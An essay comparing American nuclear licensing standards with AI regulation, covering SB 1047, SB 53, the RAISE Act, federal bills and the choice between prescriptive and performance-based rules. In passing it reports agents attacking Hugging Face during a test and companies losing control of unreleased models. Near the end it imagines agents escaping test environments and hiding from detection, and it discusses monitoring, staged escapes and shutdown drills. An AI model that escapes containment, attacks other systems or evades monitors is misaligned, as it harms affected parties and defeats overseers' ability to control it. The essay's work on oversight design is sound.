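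## "Adequate protection" and "reasonable assurance" in nuclear law and AI law

Once a company has added all the safeguards it plans to, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators have made that decision since the 1950s by requiring "reasonable assurance" that a plant will give the public "adequate protection". Adequate protection is a level of safety, and reasonable assurance is a degree of confidence that the plant reaches it.

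A plant can lack adequate protection or reasonable assurance. Suppose a regulator considers protection adequate if a plant would have no more than one core meltdown in 10,000 years. An owner who proves that a plant would melt down once in 1,000 years has given the regulator enough assurance about the risk, but the protection is inadequate. Another owner claims one meltdown in a million years, based on a single untested computer model. That plant may be very safe, but the regulator has no good reason to believe it. Neither owner should get a licence.

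### The source of the two phrases

"Adequate protection" comes from section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Before a reactor can operate, the regulator must find that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. The AEC added "reasonable assurance" and "undue risk" in its own regulations, and used "undue risk" to mean the opposite of adequate protection.

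Both phrases were at issue in the Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), also called *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. In 1956, a company applied to build a new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers were noncommittal at best about its safety, but the AEC granted a provisional construction permit anyway. Three trade unions objected that the AEC had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

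The AEC admitted it was not yet that sure. It had found reasonable assurance only that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk, and said it would demand more before allowing the reactor to operate. The Supreme Court accepted this by seven votes to two, reasoning that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked insoluble at the start. "Reasonable assurance" could therefore require more confidence at a later stage.

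The unions also feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence after the company had spent heavily on the plant. The Court replied that the AEC could give no weight to that spending, and listed the checks still to come, including a public report from the safety advisers, a hearing and review by the courts. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that sits unused.

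The reactor, Fermi 1, got its operating licence, which required reasonable assurance of safety but not a guarantee. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

An AI developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model has the same kind of momentum. A regulator can safely accept less assurance about a half-built reactor because it contains no radioactive fuel, but a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A law that copied the two nuclear stages would have to be strict before a company used a model internally, as well as before it sold access to the public.

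### When cost may count

In 1985, the NRC issued a rule about "backfits", changes it orders at plants already licensed. It would order one only if the change substantially improved safety and the improvement justified the cost. The rule made an exception for changes needed to prevent undue risk, but the NRC said it would consider costs before adopting a stricter definition of undue risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Act barred the NRC from considering cost in any decision about backfits.

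In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected part of each side's case. It held that the Act sets two tiers of safety. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it applies that requirement to a plant. Another section of the Act lets the NRC order improvements beyond adequate protection, and it may weigh costs against benefits when doing so. The court struck down the rule because it allowed the NRC to consider cost in the lower tier.

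The judges stressed that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. They endorsed a 1973 AEC ruling that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed".

For the toy plant from the earlier sections, a third cooling pump would make core damage about 7 per cent less likely. Suppose the plant will run for another 20 years and a meltdown would cost $100 billion. The pump would then prevent an expected loss of about:

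1/90,000 × 0.07 × 20 × $100 billion ≈ $1.6 million

If the pump costs $30 million, the NRC can't justify requiring it as an extra improvement. But the NRC chooses which tier applies, and if it decides that adequate protection requires a third pump, the owner has to install it, whatever it costs, or shut the plant down.

Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the NRC could consider cost in the upper tier but did not join the ruling on the lower one, because the NRC had not claimed a right to consider cost there. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that it would kill more people than an expensive safety measure could save. In that case, he thought, cost should affect what counts as adequate. People similarly argue that delaying an AI model could lead to deaths by slowing medical research. Under the majority's reading of the Act, such a benefit could not lower the protection required.

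### How compliance came to count as adequate

The NRC revised its rule in 1988 and excluded cost from the lower tier, but still did not define adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again and asked for objective criteria to separate necessary improvements from optional ones. The D.C. Circuit refused in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989). It held that the Act required no definition and that the NRC could use its technical judgement case by case. It accepted the NRC's view that no general definition could yet prevent every misuse of the phrase.

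Instead of defining "adequate protection," the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations provides it, unless something such as new information shows otherwise. When the NRC considers a backfit, it therefore usually only has to check whether the plant complies. If the plant doesn't, the NRC can order the change without considering whether the benefit justifies the cost.

This presumption developed over decades. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains that the AEC began with "licensing by order", in which its staff judged each application against broad requirements. The method was flexible but unpredictable, and in the 1970s changing standards forced owners to redesign plants already under construction. As the regulators wrote their earlier decisions into rules, they moved to "licensing by rule". Most of the rules were deterministic, so in practice a plant meets the legal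 standard largely by passing fixed tests, such as those for the largest pipe break.

New information can still change the standard. After Fukushima, the NRC decided that adequate protection required plans and equipment for a long loss of power, so it did not have to show that its 2012 order requiring them was worth the cost.

The numerical safety goals have never been part of the legal standard. NRC staff tried to change this for new types of reactor in a set of licensing rules called Part 53. Their drafts would have required applicants to show that their plants met the health goals, which would in effect have required a detailed PRA. The staff submitted a draft in March 2023, and the commissioners then rejected this requirement. The version the NRC proposed in 2024 let applicants develop their own measure of total risk. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which had argued against the staff's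 version, says that meeting such a measure would not be enough without also meeting other requirements, such as dose limits.

### The rewriting of the nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the revision will focus on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy" for the economy and national security. Under the 1987 decision, the NRC can balance safety against such benefits only above the level of adequate protection, and an executive order can't amend the Act. If the NRC gave economic benefits as a reason to lower that level, its opponents would have a strong case in court.

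According to the American Action Forum, the NRC published the final version of Part 53 in March 2026, having begun it before the order. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible rules for almost every stage of a reactor's life. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a second proposal, which would remove the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the specific exposure limits. Power Magazine reports that officials expect this change to preserve reasonable assurance.

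*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that the first major change to the reactor rules under the order became final in October. The change lets applicants use evidence from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial plant.

In November, the NRC announced that it would limit the reviews of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and other safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). In 1961, the Supreme Court had declined to assume that the AEC would yield to a company's sunk costs, and it listed a report from this committee among the checks. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned in July that the reforms must not damage public confidence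 in the NRC's independence.

These changes matter more because the NRC presumes that a plant that meets its rules provides adequate protection. If the NRC relaxes a rule, it will presume the same of a plant that meets the relaxed rule, so the level of safety can fall without any change to the phrases "adequate protection" and "reasonable assurance".

### California's bill and the change to "reasonable care"

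In 2024, the phrase "reasonable assurance" appeared in an AI bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Earlier versions required a developer to follow a safety plan that gave reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. This was close to the AEC's old formula of reasonable assurance that a reactor would run without undue risk. One version specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

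The duty also covered versions of the model that other people had modified. Opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and Meta, which published the weights of its models. They argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, and so discourage them from publishing weights.

Anthropic argued instead, in a letter to Wiener that July, that AI safety was too young a science for the state to enforce detailed standards before any harm had happened. It wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, taking into account the quality of their safety plans. In August, legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", dropped a planned new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener's office said reasonable care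 was a better-established standard, which judges had developed over centuries. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. The standard of care was not his main concern.

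The change of wording mattered because reasonable care is about how a developer behaves, while reasonable assurance is about what it can show. Suppose a developer takes every precaution that careful companies take, but its experts still can't tell whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. The developer has probably taken reasonable care, so it could have released the model under the final bill. It could not have done so under the earlier version, because it had no reasonable assurance.

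The two standards also treat cost differently. To decide whether someone took reasonable care, American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, and a developer could argue that reasonable care doesn't require a $5 billion delay to prevent it. That argument would fail under the lower tier of nuclear law. If the regulator thought a 1 in 100 chance too high, the developer would have to pay for the delay or give up the release.

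### The laws that California and New York passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and doesn't set a required level of safety. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how unlikely such an incident must be.

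A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that publishes a lax framework and follows it can comply with the law, though the framework might attract bad publicity.

New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, modelled on California's law, replaced the ban with a duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

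| Law or bill | What it requires | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act and NRC rules | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | The NRC, before the plant operates |
| SB 1047, earlier versions | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Reasonable care to prevent such a risk | The developer |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer |
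| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A published framework, which the developer follows | The developer, which also writes the standard |

The last column of the table may matter more than the wording. In their final form, none of the state AI bills listed required developers to get an official's permission before releasing a model. A state could sue after the release, but the model might already have caused harm.

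Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's approach as a way to avoid both the risk of locking in rules that don't work by legislating too early and the risk of leaving people unprotected by waiting. They say SB 53 should produce evidence that later laws can use and should not be the final stage of regulation.

### The federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

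Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. If this liability applied however careful the developer had been, it would be stricter than SB 1047's reasonable care standard, but it would apply only after someone was harmed.

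A new regulator with the power to block dangerous models also needs a standard for deciding which models are too dangerous. If Congress doesn't set one, the regulator will have to work it out case by case, as the AEC did after 1954.

### An open standard without a rulebook

AI regulators lack the decades of rules and decisions that today's nuclear standard relies on, as the AEC did when it started. By 1961, it had granted nine provisional permits for experimental power reactors under a standard that Congress had never defined, and most of the detailed rules came later. Supporters of an open standard for AI can point to this history and borrow the Supreme Court's argument that a regulator needs room for judgement when a technology is changing quickly. For example, Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research twice in 2026, so a law that had fixed the threshold in 2025 would already be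 out of date.

An open standard like the one in nuclear law would also exclude some bad arguments. Anthropic's current policy lets the company cite equally dangerous competitors as part of its case for going ahead. A regulator applying the Atomic Energy Act's standard would have to ignore that argument when deciding whether protection was adequate, because a rival's release of a similar model does not make the company's own model safer.

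Critics can reply that such a standard would be empty. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough, and he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. The AEC's early record supports this worry, because the agency approved a new type of reactor near Detroit without clear support from its own advisers. Judges might not correct a lenient regulator either, since in 1989 the court declined to second-guess the NRC's technical judgement.

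Other critics fear that requiring reasonable assurance could amount to a ban. Developers can't yet explain how a trained model will behave in every situation, so a strict regulator could decide that no evidence is enough. A developer that publishes a model's weights would also have to give assurance about everything other people might do with the model.

The same statutory words could lead to lenient or strict regulation, depending on how the regulator treats incomplete evidence. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and always fail. A lenient regulator might accept this as reasonable assurance. A strict one might refuse every application on the grounds that real attackers will try other methods. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision. Later applicants would then know what evidence had been enough,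 and critics could object if the regulator lowered its standard.

The lack of a decision-maker is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of precedent. The AEC could develop a body of rules because every owner had to ask it for a licence, and each decision became an example for the next. Under SB 53, companies make these decisions themselves, so even twenty years of releases might not produce a common standard.

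A new regulator would also make mistakes, and the 1961 case suggests a way to limit the damage. The owner of the Lake Erie reactor had to operate it successfully at several lower power levels before running it at full power, with a public hearing at each step. An AI regulator could similarly allow a release to a small group of vetted users, then to paying customers, and later to everyone. It could accept less assurance for the early steps, because the developer could still withdraw the model. It should require the most assurance before a company publishes the weights, because no one can reverse that decision.

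## Prescribed safeguards or performance targets in AI rules

A regulator that can refuse a release must also decide what to require of developers. A prescriptive rule requires specific safeguards, such as a filter on every answer about dangerous viruses. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as keeping novices from getting real help with a weapon, and lets the developer choose how to achieve it.

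"Prescriptive" and "performance-based" describe what a rule demands, while "deterministic" and "probabilistic" describe how somebody shows that a system is safe. All four combinations exist, but people easily confuse the two distinctions. Even the NRC, answering questions about its fire rules, describes a deterministic approach as one that relies on "established prescriptive regulatory requirements".

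| What the rule demands | How people show safety | Existing rule | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular safeguards | Deterministic | Duplicate safety cables in an older reactor must have a fire barrier or a set distance between them | Two employees must approve any copying of the weights, in case one is a thief |
| Particular safeguards | Probabilistic | Reactors must have certain backup equipment in case the emergency shutdown system fails | Developers must install the filter that a risk model shows would prevent the most harm |
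| A result | Deterministic | Fuel cladding must stay below 2,200 °F after the worst pipe break | Attackers must still fail when the main filter is off |
| A result | Probabilistic | A catastrophic aircraft failure must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours | The chance of an event with 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year |

The NRC used risk estimates to decide which backup shutdown equipment was worth requiring in its 1984 rule, but a plant owner doesn't need a risk estimate to comply.

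A management-based rule requires a company to write its own plan for controlling a danger and then follow it, without prescribing a particular safeguard or result. California's SB 53 is mostly a rule of this kind. In nuclear law, such plans must also meet firmer requirements. For example, every operating plant must have a fire protection plan that satisfies one of the General Design Criteria, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection for Existing Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants*.

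### Fire rules after Browns Ferry

The 1975 Browns Ferry fire damaged about 1,600 cables. In 1980, the NRC responded with Appendix R, a detailed set of fire rules that covers plants operating before 1979. Newer plants have fire conditions in their licences instead (NRC).

If one fire could reach both sets of cables for shutting down the reactor, Appendix R gives the owner three main options. The owner can separate the sets with a three-hour fire barrier, enclose one set in a one-hour fire barrier, or keep the space between them free of anything flammable and more than 20 feet wide, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. The last two options also require fire detectors and automatic fire suppression.

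Many older plants had rooms where owners could not meet these rules without major rebuilding, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Compliance also did not guarantee that a safeguard worked. Tests in the early 1990s showed that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many owners had installed to comply, could fail well before its rated time.

In June 2004, the NRC's *Voluntary Fire Protection Requirements for Light Water Reactors* gave owners an alternative, a National Fire Protection Association standard called NFPA 805. An owner who adopts it must show that the plant could keep its fuel safe in a fire, and can do so by calculating how a fire would spread or how much risk it would add. Twelve feet between cables might then be enough in a room with little to burn. The NRC explained that the old requirements predated fire PRAs, and that it expected the new option to reduce exemptions and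 unnecessary burdens. According to the agency's *Quick Facts*, both approaches provide adequate protection.

Roughly half of American reactors eventually took up the option, but the change was slow. Two companies volunteered the first plants, Shearon Harris and Oconee, in 2005, and the NRC did not approve them until 2010. In 2011, its staff sought permission for other owners to stagger their applications, and in 2012 they were considering how to treat sites that needed still more time, according to the NRC's *Related Documents About the Alternate Fire Protection Rule*.

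Much of the cost was in the analysis, which Gallucci (2018), in *Risk-Deformed Regulation*, blames on the NRC's choice of target. Gallucci, a fire-risk expert at the NRC who worked on the programme until 2014, wanted a limit on each plant's total fire risk. The NRC instead told owners to calculate how much riskier their plant would be than a hypothetical version that fully complied with the old rules. Owners worried that they would have to build two complete fire PRAs, one for the real plant and one for the hypothetical version.

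The comparison could also give different results for the same real plant, depending on which imaginary plant the owner chose. Suppose that after the toy plant switches to NFPA 805, fires damage its core 3 times in 100,000 years. If the imaginary plant has a three-hour wall between its cables, fires might damage its core once in 100,000 years. The switch then adds 2 in 100,000, which is twice the NRC's usual limit. If the imaginary plant relies on distance and sprinklers, the rate might be 2.5 in 100,000, so the switch adds only 0.5 and can pass. Both imaginary plants obey the old rules, and Gallucci notes that an owner could pick either.

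Gallucci still thinks the plants that switched are at least as safe as before, and that their owners know more about the plants' weaknesses. He is less confident about some of the improvements, because owners claimed reductions in risk that he found questionable and may have passed over better changes. This is one dissatisfied insider's account, and the NRC and the industry championed the programme. But the long delays fit his description of a process that needed much more analysis than it should have.

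### Part 53

The NRC has extended the performance-based approach to whole reactors. It affirmed the final version of Part 53, its new licensing rules, on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rules took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*), well ahead of the end-of-2027 deadline that Congress set in 2019 (Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026)). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes them as less prescriptive than the older Parts 50 and 52, which applicants can still use instead.

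Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the NRC had largely tailored the older rules to large water-cooled reactors, so many new designs do not fit them. For example, the 2,200 °F limit applies to metal tubes around solid fuel, so it is meaningless for a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. That limit is a performance target, so targets can also become outdated if they are tied to one technology. A limit on radiation dose at the edge of the site works for any design.

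An AI regulator can't copy this history directly, because it would have neither the NRC's decades of experience nor an agreed measure like the radiation dose at a plant's boundary.

### The case for prescribed safeguards

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for a law under which the government, not AI companies, would set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They argued mainly that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments.

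The letter doesn't say whether the standards should require specific safeguards or specific results. But a regulator that cannot rely on what a company says needs rules that an outsider can check, and prescriptive rules are usually easier to check. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether two employees have to approve any copying of the weights. Judging whether the weights are "secure" could take months, and the company could dispute the answer.

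A prescriptive rule is also easier for a weak regulator to use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed the proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

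For example, suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a full evaluation takes one team six weeks. With two teams, CAISI could finish about 17 of the 30 evaluations, and developers would release the other 13 models without one. If checking a list of prescribed safeguards took only a week per model, a single team could check all 30. The shorter check would show only that the safeguards were in place, and they could still fail, as Thermo-Lag did. CAISI could use its second team to test a random sample.

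A vague performance standard makes the regulator's weakness worse, because nobody can tell whether the regulator has applied it fairly. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly holding back frontier models on "unspecified criteria". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models.

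### The case for performance targets

Supporters of performance targets reply that a list of safeguards soon goes out of date. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five current practices: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, controlling access, and testing it before release. A law could require all five today, but they are defences against people who misuse a model. If legislators had prescribed filters for chatbot conversations in 2024, the filters would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

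Companies use the same argument to keep their own policies general. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one developer had not specified its security measures because it expected them to "evolve substantially". That is a good reason not to commit to the same measures for ten years, but it doesn't explain why the company can't describe its current ones.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* suggests getting around the problem by agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as models become more capable. However, changing rules can take years. The NRC took five years after the Browns Ferry fire to issue Appendix R and another 24 to offer an alternative. A legislature could speed up changes by letting an agency keep the list of safeguards and revise it every few months, with a published reason for each change.

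The other main argument for targets is that developers understand their systems better than any official does. Singer, Bateman and colleagues use this argument to defend California's law. Developers do have this expertise, but they can also use it to choose assumptions that suit them, as a reactor owner could when choosing an imaginary plant for comparison. Their expertise is therefore a better reason to let a company propose its safeguards than to let it approve them.

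### A government hazard scale

An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is mostly prescriptive. It would have federal agencies, including the Department of Energy's laboratories and the health and intelligence agencies, define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

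The proposal cites the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories as models. A nuclear facility's category mainly determines how thorough its safety analysis has to be. The operator then proposes the safeguards, and the department decides whether to approve them. A biosafety level, by contrast, comes with a list of practices and equipment, such as self-closing doors and air that flows inwards. The proposal would set required safeguards for each level, so it is closer to the biosafety model.

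For biological weapons and hacking, the agencies could start from the practices GovAI describes. Safeguards against loss of control would be much harder to prescribe, because developers themselves mostly have open research questions about them. The agencies could still require some basic precautions, such as isolated test environments, activity records that AI agents can't alter, and a tested way to shut the model down.

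Sorting the models could also be difficult, because tests can miss abilities. The proposal partly allows for this by placing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, to test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. The examiners would therefore need the skills to judge results as well as check a list.

### Amodei's principles

Amodei's position has become more specific over the past six months. In June, he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of frontier models that "do not meet high standards of safety", and compared these models to cars, aircraft and drugs (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). A regulator would have to invent the standard if it had no way to measure "high".

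In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI development. The first three are mainly management-based, because they require a company to examine its own risks and let outsiders see the results. In June, Anthropic had already proposed some details in a framework, Anthropic (2026), that would require developers to test models for four kinds of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that each developer should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

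A limit on the speed of AI development could be written as a performance target or as a prescriptive rule. A performance target might forbid a company from improving its models more than twice as fast as it once did, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was much too uncertain to enforce such a limit. A prescriptive rule might impose the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested before a company uses a much more powerful model for research. A company could obey that rule and still speed up by getting more out of its older models while it waited. The wait is easier to enforce, but the target more directly limits the pace of improvement, which is the law's aim.

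Amodei also argues that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for failing to take reasonable care. This matters most for prescriptive rules, since a company that has installed every required safeguard may be tempted to stop looking for other dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice will be enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he gives no figure, so a regulator could not use the phrase as a performance target.

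### Checking companies' plans in California

Under a management-based law, a regulator has to judge the quality of a company's plan as well as whether the company follows it. METR (2025) has published a template framework, with example wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, and does not believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company that filled in the blanks might still come close to meeting its legal duty to have a plan.

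How much this matters depends on how California applies the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues point out that the state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They think California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

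Such expertise is scarce, and the people who have it change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't discredit the report, but they suggest that the state will have to compete with the companies it oversees to hire the few people who can check those companies' claims.

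### Partial measures of the result

A performance target needs an agreed measure of the result, which a regulator must be able to apply before a disaster happens. Fire engineers can calculate how hot a cable will get, and nuclear engineers can estimate a radiation dose. Nobody has an equivalent way to estimate the chance that a general-purpose model will contribute to a catastrophe. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

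Capability tests and framework scores are partial substitutes. Capability tests measure how dangerous a model could be, but not what its safeguards prevent. Stelling and colleagues grade companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A regulator can use scores like these to compare plans, but a company with an excellent plan may still carry it out badly.

A regulator could also set a target for each safeguard. It might require a filter to stop at least 99 per cent of the dangerous requests in a secret collection. If the filter stopped all 299 requests in a random sample, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the filter met the target for that collection. The developer could use any kind of filter. The regulator would have to keep the requests secret and replace them often, because a developer that knew them could train its filter to pass the test without making it much better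 at stopping real attackers.

Incidents are hard to count because companies may not notice all of them. Suppose agents at one company escape from their test environments ten times a year, and the company notices nine of the escapes. At another company, agents escape 30 times, and the company notices six. The second company reports a third fewer escapes, although it had three times as many. A law that punished companies for the number they reported would reward the second company for failing to detect most of its escapes.

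Embedded examiners could correct for this by staging escapes. If the first company noticed 18 out of 20 staged escapes, its detection rate would be about 90 per cent, and its nine reported escapes would suggest a true total of about ten. If the second noticed only four out of 20, its six reports would suggest about 30. The correction works only if the staged escapes are about as hard to notice as the real ones, and a capable agent may hide better than an examiner does. But a regulator can measure the detection rate and set a minimum for it without telling the company how to monitor its agents.

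The same approach would work for shutting a model down. A law could require a developer to be able to stop every copy running on its own computers within ten minutes. Examiners could test this with unannounced drills, much as the NRC tests a nuclear plant's guards with mock assaults.
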